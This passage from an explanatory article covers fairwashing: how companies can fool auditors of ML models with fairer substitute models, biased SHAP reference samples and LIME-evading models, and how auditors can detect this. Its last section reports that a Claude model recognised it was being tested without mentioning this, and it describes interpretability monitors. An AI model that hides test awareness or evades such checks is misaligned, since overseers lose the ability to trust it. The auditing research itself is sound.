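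The company also does not have to fit a new substitute for every complaint. In a follow-up study, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that such substitutes could also justify unfair decisions about people outside the group that had complained. The substitutes also worked for other models whose predictions the company had not used to build them. The team concludes that detection will be difficult in practice.

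### Detecting a substitute by its errors

In the calculation above, the substitute's errors all concern women:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the real model | 300 of 1,000 | 170 of 1,000 |
| Accepted by the substitute | 300 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Share of real acceptances that the substitute also accepts | 100% | 100% |
| Share of real rejections that the substitute accepts | 0% | 15.7% |

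*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) turns this pattern into a test. The auditor calculates the error rates in the last two rows for each group, along with their complements, and compares the groups using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much probability distributions differ. If the divergence exceeds a threshold, the auditor treats the substitute as deliberately misleading. The auditor needs both models' decisions about the customers who complained, but not their parameters.

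Comparing the two models' gaps would be simpler, but an honest substitute also tends to understate discrimination. Let $T$ be the share of real acceptances that the substitute also accepts, and $F$ the share of real rejections that it accepts. If both rates are the same for men and women, the substitute conceals

$$\Delta\,(1 + F - T)$$

of the real model's gap $\Delta$. With $T = 0.9$ and $F = 0.05$, it hides 15% of the gap, so a real gap of 0.13 appears as 0.11. Only a perfect copy would hide nothing. A reduced gap therefore does not prove bad faith, while errors concentrated in one group are more suspicious.

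Shamsabadi and colleagues tested four types of model on three datasets and found that the divergence rose as the substitutes concealed more discrimination. When decision trees were used to explain a random forest trained on COMPAS, the Florida dataset used in attacks on LIME and SHAP, halving the apparent gap quadrupled the divergence.

They also tried an adaptive attack, in which the company looks for a substitute that passes the test. For one COMPAS model with a gap of 0.214, a threshold of 0.2 let through a substitute with no gap. At a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap the company could show was 0.107. The company could still hide half of the discrimination at that threshold, although the paper presents the result as robustness. Stricter thresholds let the company hide less, but they would presumably also flag more substitutes that are honest.

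An auditor who can run the test hardly needs it to find the discrimination, because the real decisions and each customer's gender are enough to calculate the real gap. The test does add evidence that the company tried to mislead someone, which could matter in court.

A company could also falsify the decisions it reports to the auditor. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) looks for inconsistencies between imperfect sources of information about a model. In tests on the Adult Income dataset, the company altered its answers just enough to meet a common legal rule of thumb that one group's rate of favourable decisions must be at least 80% of the other's. The auditor detected three ways of doing this with probabilities of 57%, 70% and 80%. Random alterations were the easiest to detect because they spread inconsistencies over the whole protected group.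 Direct tests of decisions are therefore also unreliable if the company can treat an auditor differently from a customer.

### Explanations for one person at a time

Misleading a single customer is easier than misleading a group, because the substitute has to match only one decision. Aïvodji's team fitted a separate rule list for each of 2,634 women whom the income model had placed in the lower bracket. Each list also covered the tenth of the whole group most similar to her. With enough weight on fairness, the search always found a list that reached the same decision about the woman and showed no gap between men and women among those similar people.

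A service can make a decision using every feature, including protected ones, then construct a harmless model that reaches the same decision about the customer and explain that model instead. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proves that a customer who sees one decision and one explanation can never detect this trick. The paper compares the service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour and blames their shoes.

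Harmless models of this kind are easy to find. Among all yes-or-no models that ignore the protected features, exactly half give the required answer for any one customer. If the real model is a decision tree, the service can build a harmless one by following the customer's path through the tree and deleting each question about a protected feature. An honest service that used the harmless model would return the same decision and the same explanation, so the customer cannot tell the two services apart.

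Comparing two decisions can expose a false explanation. In the earlier loan example, suppose the bank tells a woman with an income of 0.5 that her income is too low. If a man with the same income and taxes gets a loan, the explanation is false. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such applicants an incoherent pair, and they prove that a model has at least one such pair if and only if it uses protected features.

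Finding an incoherent pair can take many attempts. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German Credit and swapped protected features between real customers. Swapping sex and marital status, which the dataset combines, changed the decision in 0.27% of cases. Swapping age changed it in 1.40%, and swapping all four protected features in 4.25%. They estimate that a user must test 2,555 pairs for sex and marital status, or 160 for all four features, to be 99% confident of finding an incoherent pair if the model discriminates this much. The average rates imply somewhat lower numbers, about 1,700 and 110.

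A rejected applicant cannot submit hundreds of invented applications, and the service can block anyone who tries. A regulator with the power to demand answers could run the test in minutes. The test is quickest where discrimination is worst. In the loan example, a single pair is enough because gender decides every case. Failing to find a pair with different decisions does not prove that none exists, but it does limit how often the protected feature could matter among the kinds of applicants tested.

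### Reference data that the company selects

An auditor can rule out a substitute model by querying the real one and computing the explanations independently. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) shows that the company can still manipulate those explanations if it supplies the reference data.

In their scenario, the auditor already knows that the model favours men. The company replies that men and women differ in legitimate ways, such as physical strength for a job that involves lifting. To check this, the auditor uses SHAP to divide the gap among the features. Let $\phi_i(x, z)$ be the relevance of feature $i$ for a woman $x$, with a man $z$ as the reference. Averaging over many women and men gives

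$$\Phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\left[\phi_i(x, z)\right], \qquad \sum_i \Phi_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left[g(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_z\left[g(z)\right].$$

The relevances add up to the gap between the average scores. A large negative relevance for gender would mean that the model uses gender directly.

For privacy reasons, the company gives the auditor full records for only a sample of people. It chooses the women at random but selects men who make gender look unimportant. A toy model illustrates the effect. Suppose it accepts every man but only those women who have a high income. A woman with a low income gets a score of 0, compared with 1 for any man, so the relevances must sum to −1:

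| Reference man | His score | Relevance of gender | Relevance of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| High income | 1 | −½ | −½ |

If half of the men have high incomes, a representative sample gives gender a relevance of −0.75. Sampling only high-income men changes this to −0.5 and shifts the difference to income. Every man has the same score, so the auditor cannot detect the selection from the scores.

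Real models produce many different scores, and the auditor in the scenario has the scores of everyone in the dataset. The company therefore has to choose a sample whose scores look typical. It gives each man $z_j$ a probability $\omega_j$ of entering the sample, and minimises

$$c \sum_j \omega_j\,\Phi_s(z_j) + \lambda\,\mathcal{W}(\omega).$$

Here $\Phi_s(z_j)$ is the relevance of the sensitive feature with that man as the reference, and $c$ is 1 or −1, depending on whether the honest relevance is positive or negative. The Wasserstein distance $\mathcal{W}$ measures how far the distribution of scores shifts. The company tries different values of $\lambda$ and keeps the most favourable result among those that the auditor's statistical tests would rarely detect.

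Laberge and colleagues ran 46 attacks with samples of 200 people. The median attack reduced the sensitive feature's relevance by about 90% on COMPAS and a bank marketing dataset, and by about 50% on Adult Income and Communities and Crime. In one example from Adult Income, gender went from having the most negative relevance to having the sixth most negative. The auditor's tests consistently failed to detect the selection of the samples.

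The attack only works if features interact. In an additive model such as the bank's in the loan example, gender has the same relevance whichever man serves as the reference, so selecting the men has no effect. The attack also depends on the auditor comparing only scores. In the toy model, comparing the selected men's incomes with those of all men would reveal the selection, but the company withholds that information. It would be better for the auditor to draw the sample, by picking entries at random from its list of everyone's scores and requiring the company to provide those people's records. The company would disclose no more data than before, though the auditor would still have to make sure that the records were genuine.

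### What full access rules out

An auditor who has the parameters, the code and independently collected data doesn't have to accept anyone else's explanation. The company can no longer explain a substitute model, select the reference data or choose the settings. The auditor should still confirm that the parameters belong to the model in use, for instance by recalculating a random sample of customers' actual decisions.

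Reproducing those decisions does not validate the maps. Anders and colleagues showed that two networks can agree on realistic data while giving almost arbitrarily different explanations. Researchers have built models whose explanations hide tampering, and others that fool LIME, SHAP or feature visualization. Full access therefore prevents most system manipulation but not model manipulation.

Access is also valuable because it allows tests that don't rely on explanations. As in the loan example, an auditor can test the model by changing an applicant's gender and nothing else. The auditor can run this test on thousands of real applicants, and the company cannot influence the result by changing how the model behaves on inputs that never occur.

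Such tests can miss a lender that discriminates through a feature that stands in for gender, such as the form of address, because changing gender alone would leave the decision the same. An explanation that gives the form of address a high relevance could alert the auditor. Explanations are therefore useful for raising suspicions, which the auditor can test by changing both features together. An explanation that raises no suspicion is much weaker evidence, because the lender may have manipulated it.

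### Debugging a model that nobody has tampered with

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative from adversarial uses of explanations. In a cooperative setting, the people who provide an explanation and those who receive it want the same thing. The paper's main examples are debugging and scientific research. Medical diagnosis also fits to a degree, since a company might develop a skin cancer detection tool together with the doctors who will use it.

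A developer debugging a model easily meets the three conditions. The developer has the real model, chooses the method and the data, and has no motive to distort the result. Explanations have exposed real faults in this setting, including the reliance of the malware and vulnerability detectors on quirks of their training data. Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that an image classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright notice that appeared on many of the horse photographs. They confirmed this by adding the notice to a picture of a car, which the classifier then labelled as a horse.

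That last step explains why imperfect explanations can still be useful to developers. The developers used the map only to decide where to look, and they got their evidence from the experiment. If the map had been wrong, they would have lost some time. A regulator who clears a discriminatory lender because of a false map makes a more serious mistake and may never discover it.

A developer can lose this advantage without knowing it. Many developers buy their training data or start from a network that somebody else trained. If the supplier wants to hide a fault, the developer is in the same position as an auditor with full access and should treat reassuring maps with the same caution.

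### Proving that an explanation is genuine

Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations of individual decisions are unsuitable whenever interests conflict. A company that expects customers to use an explanation against it has an incentive to provide one that nobody can contest. It also has many to choose from, because different methods and settings explain the same decision differently. Explanations can differ even without fraud, as the toy malware detector's two different but correct maps showed.

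They also doubt that checking the explanations would help. At best, a customer can confirm that an explanation is consistent with the decision. An authority with enough access to check more could test the decisions directly, making the explanation redundant. If society is unwilling to leave the company any discretion, they argue, it should forbid opaque models for such decisions and require models that people can read. Rule lists are one example, but as Aïvodji's experiments illustrate, a readable model helps only if it is the one making the decisions.

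Other researchers want to keep opaque models but prevent the company from cheating. Le Merrer and Trédan called for cryptographic protocols that would make explanations provable, and Yadav and colleagues developed one in *ExpProof* (2025) in response to the objection by Bordt's team. The protocol combines two established techniques. In a commitment, the company publishes a short code computed from the model's parameters, which reveals nothing about them but prevents the company from changing them later. A zero-knowledge proof then convinces a customer that a calculation used the committed parameters and followed the agreed steps, again without revealing the parameters. Yadav and colleagues adapted LIME so that a company can prove in this way that it computed an explanation correctly, and tested the result on neural networks and random forests.

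The secrecy matters because explanations can reveal a lot about a model. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies that used explanations to copy models or extract private data. For a linear model, a single Gradient map reveals all the weights. In one experiment, an attacker needed only 10 Gradient maps to copy a classifier of handwritten digits with 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries using labels alone. Other attackers reconstructed a customer's private data from that customer's SHAP values. A zero-knowledge proof neither adds to this leakage nor reduces it, since the customer still receives the explanation.

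A proof stops some of the tricks described so far, but not all of them:

| How the company misleads | Does a proof stop it? |
|---|---|
| It explains a fairer substitute | Yes, if the company also proves that each decision came from the committed model |
| It reruns LIME until the result looks good | Only if the company cannot choose the random numbers |
| It selects the reference data | Only if somebody else draws the sample |
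| It builds a model that behaves differently on artificial inputs | No |
| It manipulates the parameters so that gradient-based maps mislead | No |

ExpProof relies on LIME, which is easy to fool with a model like those Slack's team built, which behave differently on artificial inputs. The company could commit to such a model and give the customer a valid proof that LIME assigns race no relevance, and the customer would still be misled.

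A lender could in principle use the same cryptography to prove that the committed model would have made the same decision if the applicant's gender had been different, which is more useful than proving that it ran LIME correctly. This is the paired test from *The Bouncer Problem*, but the applicant wouldn't have to submit any invented applications. The proof would not rule out discrimination through features related to gender, but it would establish a precise fact about the decision without depending on an explanation method. Bordt's team therefore seems right that unverified explanations are poor evidence, and the technical remedies are most convincing when they verify facts about decisions.

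### What European law requires

European law gives people rights to an explanation but does not specify the method. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can demand meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions that concern them. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice clarified this right in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check.

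The court held that the customer is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result may be enough. If the company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests.

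A fairer substitute would not meet this standard, because it does not describe the procedure actually applied. The customer could not tell the difference, but an authority that receives the confidential information might be able to. The court's suggestion about different personal data also points towards testing the model rather than listing relevances. A statement of how altered data would change the result is easier to check than an explanation map, since anyone with access to the model can enter the data and see whether the result changes as stated.

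Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a further right, which lets people affected by certain decisions demand an explanation from the organisation that made them. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and recruitment, when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. In their 2022 paper, Bordt and colleagues examined an earlier draft of the Act and found no general duty to explain decisions. The draft required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, but didn't specify what this meant technically.

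Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for these high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, so the article may have little practical effect before then. Neither the article nor the court ruling requires a company to show that its explanation is robust or came from the deployed model. Whether these rights help people contest unfair decisions will depend largely on how often authorities use their power to investigate beyond the explanation a company gives.

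### Explanations of language models

The same question arises for language models, which can describe their own reasoning in words but may leave out what matters. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it more urgent to inspect the network's internal activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic tool for this purpose. One language model translates the internal activity into text, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithful explanations. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool's output contained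 signs that the model had recognised it was being tested without mentioning this, and the researchers checked such findings with independent methods. Lindsey writes that such tools now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic is examining its own models, so this is closer to debugging than to an outside audit. A regulator who received only the translated text would still have to establish which model it came from and who had trained the translator.
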